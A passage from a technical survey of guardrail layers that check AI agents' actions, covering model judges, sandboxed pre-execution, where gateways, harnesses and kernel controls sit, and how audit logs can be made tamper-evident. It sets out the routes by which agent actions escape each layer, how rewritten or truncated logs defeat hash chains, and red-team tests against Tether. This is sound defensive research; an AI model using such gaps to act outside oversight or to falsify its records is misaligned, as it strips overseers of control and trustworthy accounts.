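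Different models can also make similar mistakes. *Think Before You Act* cites Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who found that a decision model's errors overlapped with those of ordinary language-model judges. Those judges scored finished answers, so the overlap may differ when models judge actions.

The judge's task may matter more than which model does the judging. PolicyGuide's verifier was the same model as the agent, yet on 40 telecom tasks it raised the share solved in all four runs from 25.0% to 67.5%. The share was 35.0% when the verifier received the policy as plain text instead of a graph, and 32.5% when the agent received the graph and there was no verifier. A model can evidently catch its own mistakes if software keeps track of the procedure and prompts it about one step at a time.

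Choosing a different judge model does not help when the judge and the agent lack the same fact. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for deleting temporary files and rebuilding a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command removes only temporary files in one project but removes the source code in another.

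The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox first, gives the judge a short report of what happened, and restores the earlier state if the judge rejects the result. Its tests used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command destroyed a protected file, each paired with a harmless twin. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, five of which use a model judge. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. Caper and auto mode used the same judge model in these tests, so a better model does not explain Caper's lead over auto mode.

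Wu and colleagues built these tasks around hidden behaviour, which favours a system that observes effects. The gap was smaller on another benchmark, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others. The method also works only for effects that software can undo, so Caper's sandbox has no network connection.

Restricting the judge's inputs guards against the same text misleading both models. Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's argument that a deletion is safe or instructions planted in a web page. AlignmentCheck, by contrast, reads the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a changed goal but may also carry the attacker's framing. When Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and tool results, its classifier did worse on unauthorised actions. Withholding the user's messages along with those inputs produced the fewest misses, but the classifier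 then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The restriction also removes useful evidence. If an agent tries to cancel a computing job, auto mode's classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Software can supply some missing facts without passing on untrusted text. For example, Anthropic now tells the classifier whether a code repository is public. The origin labels in FIDES and FORGE could also show the classifier where an argument came from.

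Code checks that run after the judge are not affected by its misreadings, but they enforce only the rules someone has written. If a judge accepts a fraudulent invoice, the assistant's daily cap still limits the loss to 500 euros per recipient. No similar cap can protect personal data, because a single email to the wrong person is already a full breach. Code can block all emails to recipients who are not on the approved list, regardless of content, but the operator then has to accept that some legitimate emails will also be blocked.

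## Deployed products: where the layer sits and which actions it sees

A rule that blocks emails to unapproved recipients works only if every email passes through the check. If the guardrail layer checks only calls to the email tool, a coding agent could bypass it by writing a script that connects directly to the mail server.

Vendors offer guardrail layers in four positions: a gateway in front of the tools, the harness's own permission system, a policy engine inside the agent's process, and the operating-system kernel, which carries out file and network operations for every program. The position determines which actions a layer can check and how much information it has about each one. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) worked out the coverage of each position and tested part of the result on real products.

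### A gateway in front of the tools

Many agents reach their tools through separate programs called tool servers, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing and calling tools. A gateway sits on the connection between the harness and these servers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Operators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. A rule for the assistant's transfers, adapted from an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, might look like this:

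```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BankTool___transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"assistant-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The rule allows any logged-in user's agent to call the transfer tool if the amount is at most 500. A real rule needs the gateway's full identifier. Once an operator attaches a set of policies to a gateway, the gateway denies every call that no rule permits. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

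According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can use the caller's identity, the tool's name and the call's arguments. The model cannot change the identity, which comes from a login token, but it supplies the arguments, so the rule has to limit what they may contain. A rule can also call a classifier, for example to block text that scores above 0.7 for violence.

Like Progent's rules, the transfer rule above cannot enforce the daily cap. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar leaves out loops and stateful operations, which keeps decisions fast and lets software analyse the rules in advance. AWS's analysis tool can detect a rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also show that an edit that looks like a restriction permits more. Ray's undecidability result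 requires counters, so it does not apply to Cedar, which has none.

An operator who wants the daily cap must keep the running total elsewhere, such as in the transfer tool. AWS has also published Dogwood, an extension of Cedar with rules about the history of tool calls. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) cites Dogwood as an example of tracking counts and rate limits, which is close to what the cap needs.

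When an agent asks for a list of tools, the AgentCore gateway also leaves out those that the rules would always deny, so the model is less likely to try to call them. These controls apply only to traffic that the operator routes through the gateway.

Google Cloud offers a similar check on proposed tool calls, with constraints written in English. In one of its examples, an agent may not start a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user can still plan the campaign with the agent, because the check runs only when the model proposes the tool call that would start it.

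### Blocking and only recording

AgentCore has two settings that determine whether a rule blocks a call. Each policy is either active or log-only, and so is the policy engine, which holds the policies. AWS calls the engine's active setting "ENFORCE". Under a log-only setting, the software records the decision it would have made but lets the call through.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* lists blocking as the default for both settings, but the technical reference, *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, requires the operator to set the engine's mode. Either way, the operator must first create an engine and attach it to a gateway.

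Log-only mode helps with the threshold problem described earlier. An operator can run a new rule on real traffic for a few weeks and count how many decisions it would have changed. If the count stays at zero, enabling the rule will probably not disrupt current work. A sample of the recorded scores can also help the operator choose a threshold before any customer encounters a false block.

The mode is easy to misread because an engine in log-only mode blocks nothing, even if every policy in it is active. In one AWS example, a policy has the status "ACTIVE" and the enforcement mode "LOG_ONLY", so it runs but cannot stop a call. Someone checking whether an agent has working controls would need to look at the enforcement mode of both the policy and the engine.

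### The harness's own permission system

A harness can check a tool call before running it. It can inspect the tool's name, the arguments and the session so far, which is more than a gateway usually receives. Claude Code checks calls this way, either by asking the user or, in auto mode (the default for individual and team plans), by letting a classifier decide.

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can also run commands in a sandbox, a safeguard that sharply reduced successful attacks in Jing's tests. Toyoda and colleagues classify sandboxes separately, as prevention, because they block operations without consulting the policy. A sandbox that allows writing only inside the project folder cannot tell whether the user wanted a deletion there. The permission system can at least ask the user or the classifier.

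Operators who run several harnesses have to configure each one separately. Microsoft complains that controls are spread across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines. To fix this, it proposes the Agent Control Specification, a portable file that defines when and how to apply policies in any framework.

### A policy engine inside the agent's process

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source set of controls that developers can add to an agent as middleware, which is code that the agent framework runs around each step. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a loan assistant has tools to check a credit score, look up interest rates and approve a small loan. The middleware permits only the first two, so the assistant cannot approve a loan.

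The toolkit uses extension points that frameworks already provide, so developers do not have to rewrite the agent, as Microsoft (2026) notes. It also needs no separate service, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Agent Service Integration*. The check runs only in agents whose developers have added it.

The policy engine runs in the same process as the agent's tools, so a tool that runs arbitrary code there might be able to alter the engine. This makes Anderson's second requirement, protection against tampering, harder to meet. A gateway on another machine does not have this weakness.

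Toyoda and colleagues list argument values as the only information available to an in-process engine. This seems too narrow, because Microsoft's loan example selects tools by name, as do the rules in Progent, which Toyoda and colleagues put in the same group.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect when a series of individually permitted actions combine to do harm. For example, if the policy lets an agent read a customer database and send messages, the toolkit would let the agent send the database in a message. The origin labels in FIDES and FORGE address this case. The toolkit also does not detect prompt injection that has corrupted the agent's reasoning, though it can still block a resulting call that the policy forbids.

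A product's name does not always show where the layer sits. Microsoft presents the toolkit as in-process middleware, but Toyoda and colleagues ran its enforcement module as a gateway, where it checks fewer routes.

### The operating-system kernel

An ordinary program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A check in the kernel therefore covers, in principle, scripts and background programs as well as tool calls. ActPlane, a research system, enforces agent policies through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. According to Sistla and colleagues, NVIDIA's OpenShell combines kernel-level limits on file access with rules about network connections.

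The kernel has much less information about what an action means. When the assistant pays the plumber, the kernel handles a connection to the bank but has no field for the amount, the recipient or the tool. A control at this level could block connections to every server except the bank's, but it could not enforce the daily cap. The control also has to separate the agent's activity from that of other programs on the machine.

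### Fifteen routes from a decision to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes through which a model's decision can take effect, and worked out which of these routes each of eight designs would check. One design has no guardrail layer. Three use a gateway. The first has only the gateway, the second adds a firewall that blocks network connections outside the gateway, and the third also connects local tool servers through the gateway. Of the other four designs, one uses the harness's permissions, one combines those permissions with a gateway, one uses an in-process engine, and one uses the kernel.

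In the table below, "full gateway" means the third gateway design. The "harness" column also covers the in-process engine and the combination of harness and gateway, because all three have the same results. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the operator connected the parts.

| Route | Plain gateway | Full gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool function that affects only the program's own memory | No | No | Yes | No |
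| File or network operation that the harness performs directly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Command run as a separate program | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program that keeps running after the call has ended | No | No | No | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request to a local service that acts or passes it on | No | No | No | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over the web protocol HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
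| Call to a local tool server through its standard input and output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server through another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Task handed to a scheduler or similar service | No | No | No | Depends |
| Model's text carried out without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
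| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

A plain gateway reliably checks one route, a harness permission system checks five, and a layer in the kernel checks 13. Every design with less coverage than the kernel misses the same five routes: direct operations by the harness, local services, schedulers, programs that keep running after the call ends, and requests from a tool server back to the harness.

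Approval at the start may not be enough when a program outlives the call that started it. After the harness approves an agent's request to start a program and the call ends, the program can keep opening files and connecting to servers for hours without the harness checking again. A task handed to a scheduler is even harder to trace, because a different program eventually carries it out.

The classification of direct file operations is more debatable. Toyoda and colleagues count this route as unchecked by a harness and give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples. But Claude Code's permission system was built to prompt the user before changing files, so its harness does check the request, though not whether the tool then changes the named file. The result for this route probably depends on the harness, and the researchers classified Claude Code from its documentation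 without running it.

They also conclude that combining a gateway with the harness's permissions gives the layer more information but no extra coverage. That is true of the five escaping routes, but for two other routes the table marks a plain gateway as "depends" and the combined design as "no". Adding the harness's check should not remove any coverage the gateway already had, so the combination may cover somewhat more than the table suggests.

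### Comparing the layer's records with the kernel's

A layer's log contains only the actions that reached the layer, so it cannot show which actions the layer missed. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recorded the kernel's activity with a separate sensor, Tracee, and compared it with each layer's decisions. They counted an action as checked if it reached the layer, bypassed if it took effect without reaching the layer, and prevented if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocked it. If the layer reported an action as denied, they confirmed that the kernel had recorded no trace of its effect.

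Each test used the same 15 actions. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and connecting directly to the network. The agent harness, Pi, replayed the actions from a script without a language model, so every layer received the same test. Before each run, the software tried an action that the policy should deny and continued only if the layer denied it. This kept the researchers from mistaking a layer that was still starting for one with poor coverage.

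The results matched the derived table for the actions they tested:

- Microsoft's toolkit, run as a plain gateway, checked only the HTTP tool calls. Adding a firewall also blocked the two direct network connections.
- Routing the local tool servers through the gateway extended its checks to their calls.
- Pi's permission system and its in-process engine checked both kinds of tool call, but none of the other eight actions.
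- ActPlane, at the kernel, checked seven of the 15 actions. It allowed six and denied one, an attempt to start a program.

ActPlane missed all seven tool calls and one direct network connection. A layer in the kernel could in principle cover these actions, but a product covers only the operations for which its developers have installed a hook, a piece of code that runs when the operation occurs. ActPlane had no hook for the tool calls, and the network connection went through a gap described in its documentation. Its kernel programs also failed to load on two other Linux versions that the researchers tried.

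ActPlane and the harness permission system missed mostly different actions. In separate runs, the harness checked all seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15. The test did not run them together, but the result supports Toyoda and colleagues' recommendation to combine checks at different levels. For example, the harness could enforce the daily cap on transfers, and the kernel control could stop a script from connecting to an unknown server.

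The experiment tested only four of the 15 routes: HTTP tool calls, calls to local tool servers through standard input and output, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. The rest of the table, including every "depends", comes from analysis. The list of routes comes from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, and nothing proves it is complete.

Coverage also does not measure whether decisions are right. A gateway that approves every HTTP call would count as checking all of them. The researchers did not measure false blocks or test the layers against an attacker, so the one program ActPlane denied does not show that it would stop an attack.

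### An exact rule over a general shell

Even when a layer covers an action, it may have to infer what the action does. Suppose an agent has an `upload(file, destination)` tool, and a rule forbids uploading sensitive files. The call names the file, so code can look up whether it is sensitive and apply the rule exactly. An agent that uses a shell can instead run a script, and the command names the script but not necessarily the files it will read or the servers it will contact.

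Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, built Tether to enforce such rules on shell commands. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and runs the same upload command again. A rule based only on the command must treat both uploads alike. Tether allows the first and denies the second because the copied inventory makes the report sensitive.

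It handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command in a sandbox with a disposable layer over the file system, so changes do not yet affect the real files. A local program holds outgoing network requests.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel.
3. It translates them into a short vocabulary of 11 actions, such as read, copy and upload, and updates the labels on the affected files.
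4. It applies the policy. If every action complies, the changes take effect and the network requests go out. Otherwise it discards them.

Like Caper, Tether runs a command before deciding, but it uses rules instead of a model judge. The rules are exact, and the researchers proved seven properties of their benchmark policy for sequences of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's conversation if it was not there at the start.

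The third step is approximate. System calls show that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether the second contains anything from the first. Tether treats the second file as if it does. As a result, it doesn't miss flows that pass through the files it tracks, but it also marks some harmless files as sensitive. For example, a search through the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read those secrets and blocks what follows.

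The researchers replayed recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, with 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs. They compared Tether with auto mode, using both its normal rules and a version that also received Tether's policy:

| Layer | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, and seven involved servers not named in the task. The researchers argue that these 57 blocks were correct under the policy. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive files, such as the disk search, so the approximation itself caused false blocks in only about 1% of harmless runs.

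The 100% figure needs more caution because the test included only runs in which Tether could follow every action. It excluded background programs and databases, although a stricter policy can stop the agent from starting or contacting them. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone or something to read the content. For instance, if an agent is allowed to edit a program, its system calls look the same whether it fixes a fault or inserts one.

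The researchers also used benchmark runs to improve the policy before reporting these results. A language model proposed rules, and the researchers tested them on the recorded runs and revised those that blocked too much. The policy may therefore do worse on unfamiliar work. In a separate test, an AI agent tried to get past successive versions of Tether on 10 tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed faults in the translation step. This is good evidence that the faults were real, but 10 tasks are too few to show that none remain.

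Toyoda and colleagues also list background programs and local services among the routes that escape every design below the kernel. Tether can stop an agent from using them, but it cannot follow data the agent has already passed to them. An operator whose agents depend on a database would have to accept that gap or add a separate check inside the database.

The operator of the assistant that pays the plumber can avoid most of this difficulty by giving it a transfer tool and no shell. The amount and recipient then arrive as separate arguments, so the layer does not have to infer them. A coding agent usually needs the shell to be useful, so its operator has to choose between limiting what the agent can do and accepting approximate rules.

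### What is available and what people use

Most products sit where they cover only a narrow range of actions. In Toyoda and colleagues' classification, 20 of the 45 configurations with some form of control are gateways, and only two work at the kernel. One of those two is a group of sandboxes, which block operations without applying an agent policy. A gateway is easier to install than a kernel control, and it receives the names and arguments that most business rules need.

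These counts do not measure how widely people use the products. The list includes research systems such as CaMeL and FORGE alongside commercial gateways, and some products appear several times in different configurations. Each entry also counts equally, regardless of how many customers the product has.

AWS's and Microsoft's announcements are no better as measures of use, because they describe what customers can install. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) lists 13 regions where customers can use the service. Microsoft lists integrations with popular agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and a plugin in the marketplace of Dify, another agent platform. Toyoda and colleagues cite a study of 399 open-source repositories that use policies written as code, but the study covers software projects in general, not agents.

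A useful survey would need to record where each layer sits and whether it blocks anything. An organisation with an AgentCore engine in log-only mode could truthfully say it has a guardrail layer, even though the engine blocks no tool calls.

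## Audit trails: what they record and what they can prove

Even in log-only mode, a guardrail layer produces an audit trail, an ordered record of proposed actions, verdicts, approvals and results. If a user denies having authorised a payment, this trail may be the only account of what the assistant did. Its value in such a dispute depends on what it records, who wrote it, and who could have changed it since.

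### What an entry should contain

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes logs from evidence. Developers write logs to debug their own software, so each part of a program records whatever its author found useful. Auditors may read the trail years later, without access to the system. Tallam therefore proposes one record per decision. Each record would have the same fields, make any changes detectable, and contain enough context to be understood if other records are missing.

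For the assistant's second payment to the plumber, the entry might look like this:

```
DECISION
time            2026-10-05 14:03:11 UTC
agent           payment assistant 2.4, model version 2026-08
acting for      user 118
proposed call   transfer(recipient = plumber, account ending 4471,
                         amount = 200.00 EUR)
relied on       invoice 2 (hash 7c1e...); sent today: 250.00 EUR;
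                access not revoked
policy          payment rules, version 7
verdict         allow: 250 + 200 = 450, within the cap of 500
approval        none required
previous entry  hash 3fa0...
```

RESULT
time            2026-10-05 14:03:13 UTC
decision        hash b95d...
result          bank accepted the transfer, reference 90312
previous entry  hash b95d...
```

The layer records its decision before the money moves, so the result needs its own entry. Adding the result to the finished entry later would look the same as tampering with it.

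The exact arguments matter most for the daily cap, because an entry that recorded only "transfer" could not show whether the assistant stayed within the cap. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found this gap in a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient.

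With the policy version and the facts the layer looked up, an auditor can rerun a deterministic check and compare the verdicts. If a model judge made the decision, the entry should also contain the judge's version, its score and the threshold, although a second run may produce a different score. The "relied on" field can show that the invoice was in the conversation, but not that it caused the model to propose the payment.

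Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder with eight groups of fields. It records the call the model proposed separately from the call that ran, which matters when a guardrail layer changes an amount. It also records hashes of the agent's program and tools, whether the agent was in a test or live environment, and which other agent delegated the task.

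Fixed fields make a trail easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the guardrail's decision on a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers designed both the failure and the questions, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller benefit.

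Several parties usually have to contribute to the audit trail. The agent's developer has to build recording into the software and give users a way to see what the agent did for them. The organisation that deploys the agent decides how to protect the records and which events should raise an alarm. When several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them has to make sure their records can be combined, because otherwise nobody may be able to tell which agent started a payment.

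### Unaltered, complete, true and durable

Vendors often describe a log as "tamper-proof" or "verifiable", which can refer to any of four different properties:

- **Unaltered:** nobody has changed or removed an entry since the software wrote it.
- **Complete:** every relevant action has an entry.
- **True:** each entry describes what actually happened.
- **Durable:** the entry is in permanent storage before the action proceeds, so a crash cannot erase it.

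A log can have any one of these properties and lack the others. If the assistant pays the plumber through a route the layer does not cover, the log may be unaltered, true and durable, but it is incomplete.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

Hash chains protect only the first property. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the trail holds three decisions: *e*₁ allows the morning's payment of 250 euros, *e*₂ allows the payment of 200, and *e*₃ denies the payment of 100. Leaving out the result entries, the layer computes:

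- *h*₁ = H(*e*₁)
- *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂)
- *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃)

Now suppose someone changes the amount in the second entry from 200 to 150.

1. An auditor recomputes *h*₂ from the altered entry and gets a value that differs from the stored one.
2. If the person has also replaced the stored *h*₂, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the layer computed *h*₃ from the old *h*₂.
3. If the person has replaced *h*₃ as well, the chain is consistent again. An auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong.

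Hash functions are public, so anyone who can write to the whole log can rebuild the chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a layer that screens agents' genome design work, acknowledges this limit in its own chain. The chain detects accidental damage and changes by people without full access, but not a rewrite by an administrator who controls both the log and the program that verifies it.

Removing entries from the end is even easier. The first two entries form a valid chain by themselves, so an auditor can't detect that the third was deleted without knowing the latest hash or the number of entries.

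Bindschaedler and colleagues measured these limits by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final entry. It detected none of the alternative histories they created, each of which had its own consistent chain.

### Checkpoints, Merkle trees and changing keys

Operators can address the rewriting problem by regularly giving the latest hash to someone they do not control. If an outside auditor holds the original *h*₃, a rebuilt chain will not match it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, suggests storing the hash in a public log or in write-once storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that others must still trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's own systems.

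Bindschaedler and colleagues put their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. This exposed every alternative history in their test. They think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient.

Entries made since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of entries exposed. Checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These estimates combine measured usage with assumed prices, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure.

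A Merkle tree reduces the work of proving that a batch contains a particular entry. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*)). To prove that the second entry belongs to the batch, the operator supplies that entry, *a* and H(*c*, *d*). The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the checkpoint. In a batch of 1,024 entries, the operator needs to supply only ten hashes to prove that an entry belongs, and the auditor does not have to see the other entries.

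Regularly changing the secret key protects older log entries from someone who breaks in later. The software adds a message authentication code to each entry, a value that only someone with the key can compute. If the key never changed, an intruder who stole it could forge the whole history. *EmLog* (2017) summarises a solution that Bellare and Yee formalised in 1997. The system derives each new key from the old one with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, then erases the old key. An intruder who steals the current key cannot recover earlier ones, but a verifier who kept the first key can recompute them all.

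This property is called forward integrity, and it has three practical limits:

- It doesn't reveal that someone has removed the last entries, as *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) notes. A combined code over the whole file can fix this.
- In an early version by Schneier and Kelsey, the verifier has to derive every key in sequence, so checking a late entry takes longer as the log grows. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) counts this as a main drawback on small devices.
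- It protects against later intruders but not against a dishonest operator who secretly keeps the old keys.

Researchers still use the technique in fast logging systems, and *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) proves a similar property for its design. But such schemes are easy to get wrong. *EmLog* reports that a researcher recovered secret keys and forged entries in two later families of them.

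### Records that are false or missing from the start

All these techniques protect an entry only after the software has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that software is unreliable. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding harness, and made aider record falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

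In all 16 agent frameworks examined, only the harness wrote the record. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software.

Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, lost tool calls from the record in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the calls nor the rejection. The missing calls never ran, so the record did not hide any effects, but an investigator checking whether the model had tried something forbidden would get the wrong answer. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

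Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues changed 115 records in one place each and asked readers whether anyone had altered them:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. The researchers had refined their changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one, so readers would probably notice cruder changes more often.

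A record kept outside the harness was much better at revealing alterations. The sandbox recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and software compared that record with the harness's own. Using rules fixed before the runs, the software found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copy of the calls matched the sandbox's record exactly, so a provider could also keep the outside record.

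Ordinary programming faults can also leave a log incomplete. The prototype by Jing recorded every decision, execution and receipt when it handled one case at a time. When several processes wrote to the log at once, it silently lost entries:

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 damaged lines, which the software skipped without warning when it read the log. Jing prevented the losses by letting only one process write at a time and waiting for the disk to finish each write. No entries disappeared in five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A hash chain built afterwards from the surviving entries would have passed verification despite the gaps. Numbering the entries before writing them would have exposed most of the losses, because an auditor could look for missing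 numbers.

Numbering records cannot reveal an action that never reached the layer. Tallam calls the records in his architecture "complete by construction" because the software creates one for every decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's guarantees. These positions are compatible if "complete" refers only to decisions, but an investigator usually wants to know about all actions.

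### Matching a claim to its evidence

Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it names a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and the rule for deciding. For each record, the claim should also name the writer. "Our agent is safe" fails this test before an auditor opens a single log. Zhao sets out the evidence for six common claims:

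| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the documented one | Versions of the model, tools and controls in the run records, matched with those in force | Whether the documentation covers controls such as approval gates |
| Every external action is in the log | A comparison, in both directions, with a record that the agent does not write | Actions that bypassed both records |
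| A person approves every external message | Approvals on a separate server that cover the exact recipient and content | What the approver understood |
| The agent follows its policy | The policy version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "reveal no personal data" |
| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | Hashes and signatures checked against an outside checkpoint, plus an independent record | Events missing from both records; whether tampering is impossible |
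| An evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | A named version, a simple method for comparison, and a repeatable test | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented law firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that in March a person approved every external email with an attachment. The auditor has the agent's own log and two records that the agent did not produce: a list of approvals from an authorisation server and delivery records from the mail gateway.

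- For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment's hash, so it meets the policy.
- A second email has only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. The server's list is complete and contains no approval for it, so the claim is false.
- For a third email, the firm lost the server's records for that hour. The auditor cannot decide whether anyone approved it, since a missing record doesn't prove that there was no approval.
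- The gateway also shows a fourth email that is absent from the agent's signed and verified log. A person may have sent it from the same account, so this case stays undecided as well.

One unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim that an agent sent only approved emails, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every email it sent. Zhao proves that the agent's own log cannot provide this evidence. Suppose the agent sent two approved emails in March and recorded both. If it had also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log, the log would be identical, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot tell whether the third email was sent. Signing the log or storing its hash elsewhere does not help, because the signature and hash would also be the same in both cases.

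The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and that the agent's operators cannot change it. A record from a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm may not satisfy a regulator who suspects the whole firm. Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment.

The bank statement can serve as a second record for checking the assistant's daily cap. If the assistant can pay from only one account, an auditor can add up the day's payments to each recipient without reading the assistant's log. But if the user also pays from that account, a total of 550 euros to the plumber does not show that the assistant broke the rule. Giving the assistant its own account would remove this ambiguity and would probably cost less than a more elaborate log.

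### Saving the record before the action

If a guardrail layer allows a payment before saving the log entry, a crash can erase the record after the money has gone. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that no cryptographic technique removes this problem. Either the payment waits until the record is stored, or the only record is in memory for a time.

Software often treats a write as finished while the data is still in the operating system's memory. A program can instead synchronise the data, which means waiting until it reaches permanent storage. Beshane's prototype offers a fast mode that does not wait and two modes that do, which differ in how much of the file's information they synchronise. In each mode, the caller gets a signed receipt showing whether the record is durable. If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of continuing with a gap in the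 log.

Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four simultaneous workers:

| Mode | Median time per decision | Decisions per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy check, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, no waiting | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Synchronise the data | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Synchronise everything | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for storage made each decision about 113 times slower. A 16-millisecond wait hardly matters for a bank transfer, but 240 decisions per second could be too few for a large service. Adding workers did not raise the rate, which stayed near 243 per second because only one worker could write at a time. The median wait grew from 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight. An operator could wait for storage only before payments and other irreversible actions, and use the fast mode for the rest.

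After a restart, the prototype checked the log before accepting new decisions. It discarded an unfinished final record but rejected the log if an earlier record was damaged or missing. Opening and checking 100,000 records took 0.67 seconds, and reading and sorting them took another 0.30 seconds.

Beshane built this version because an earlier prototype failed to reproduce the performance figures in a previous paper. The new results come from one machine running a single simple policy, and they exclude network delays. The receipt depends on the storage device working as documented and does not protect against losing the device.

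A saved decision to allow an action does not show whether the action was carried out. If the machine crashes during a payment, after saving the decision but before saving the result, the log shows that the payment was authorised but not whether it went through. The operator then has to check with the bank before trying again, or the recipient may be paid twice.

### Storage, private data and model reasoning

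Basic recording takes little time or storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. At 10,000 events a day, the full recorder would use about 1.9 gigabytes a year. These figures come from synthetic events, and storing full copies of the documents an agent reads could take far more space.

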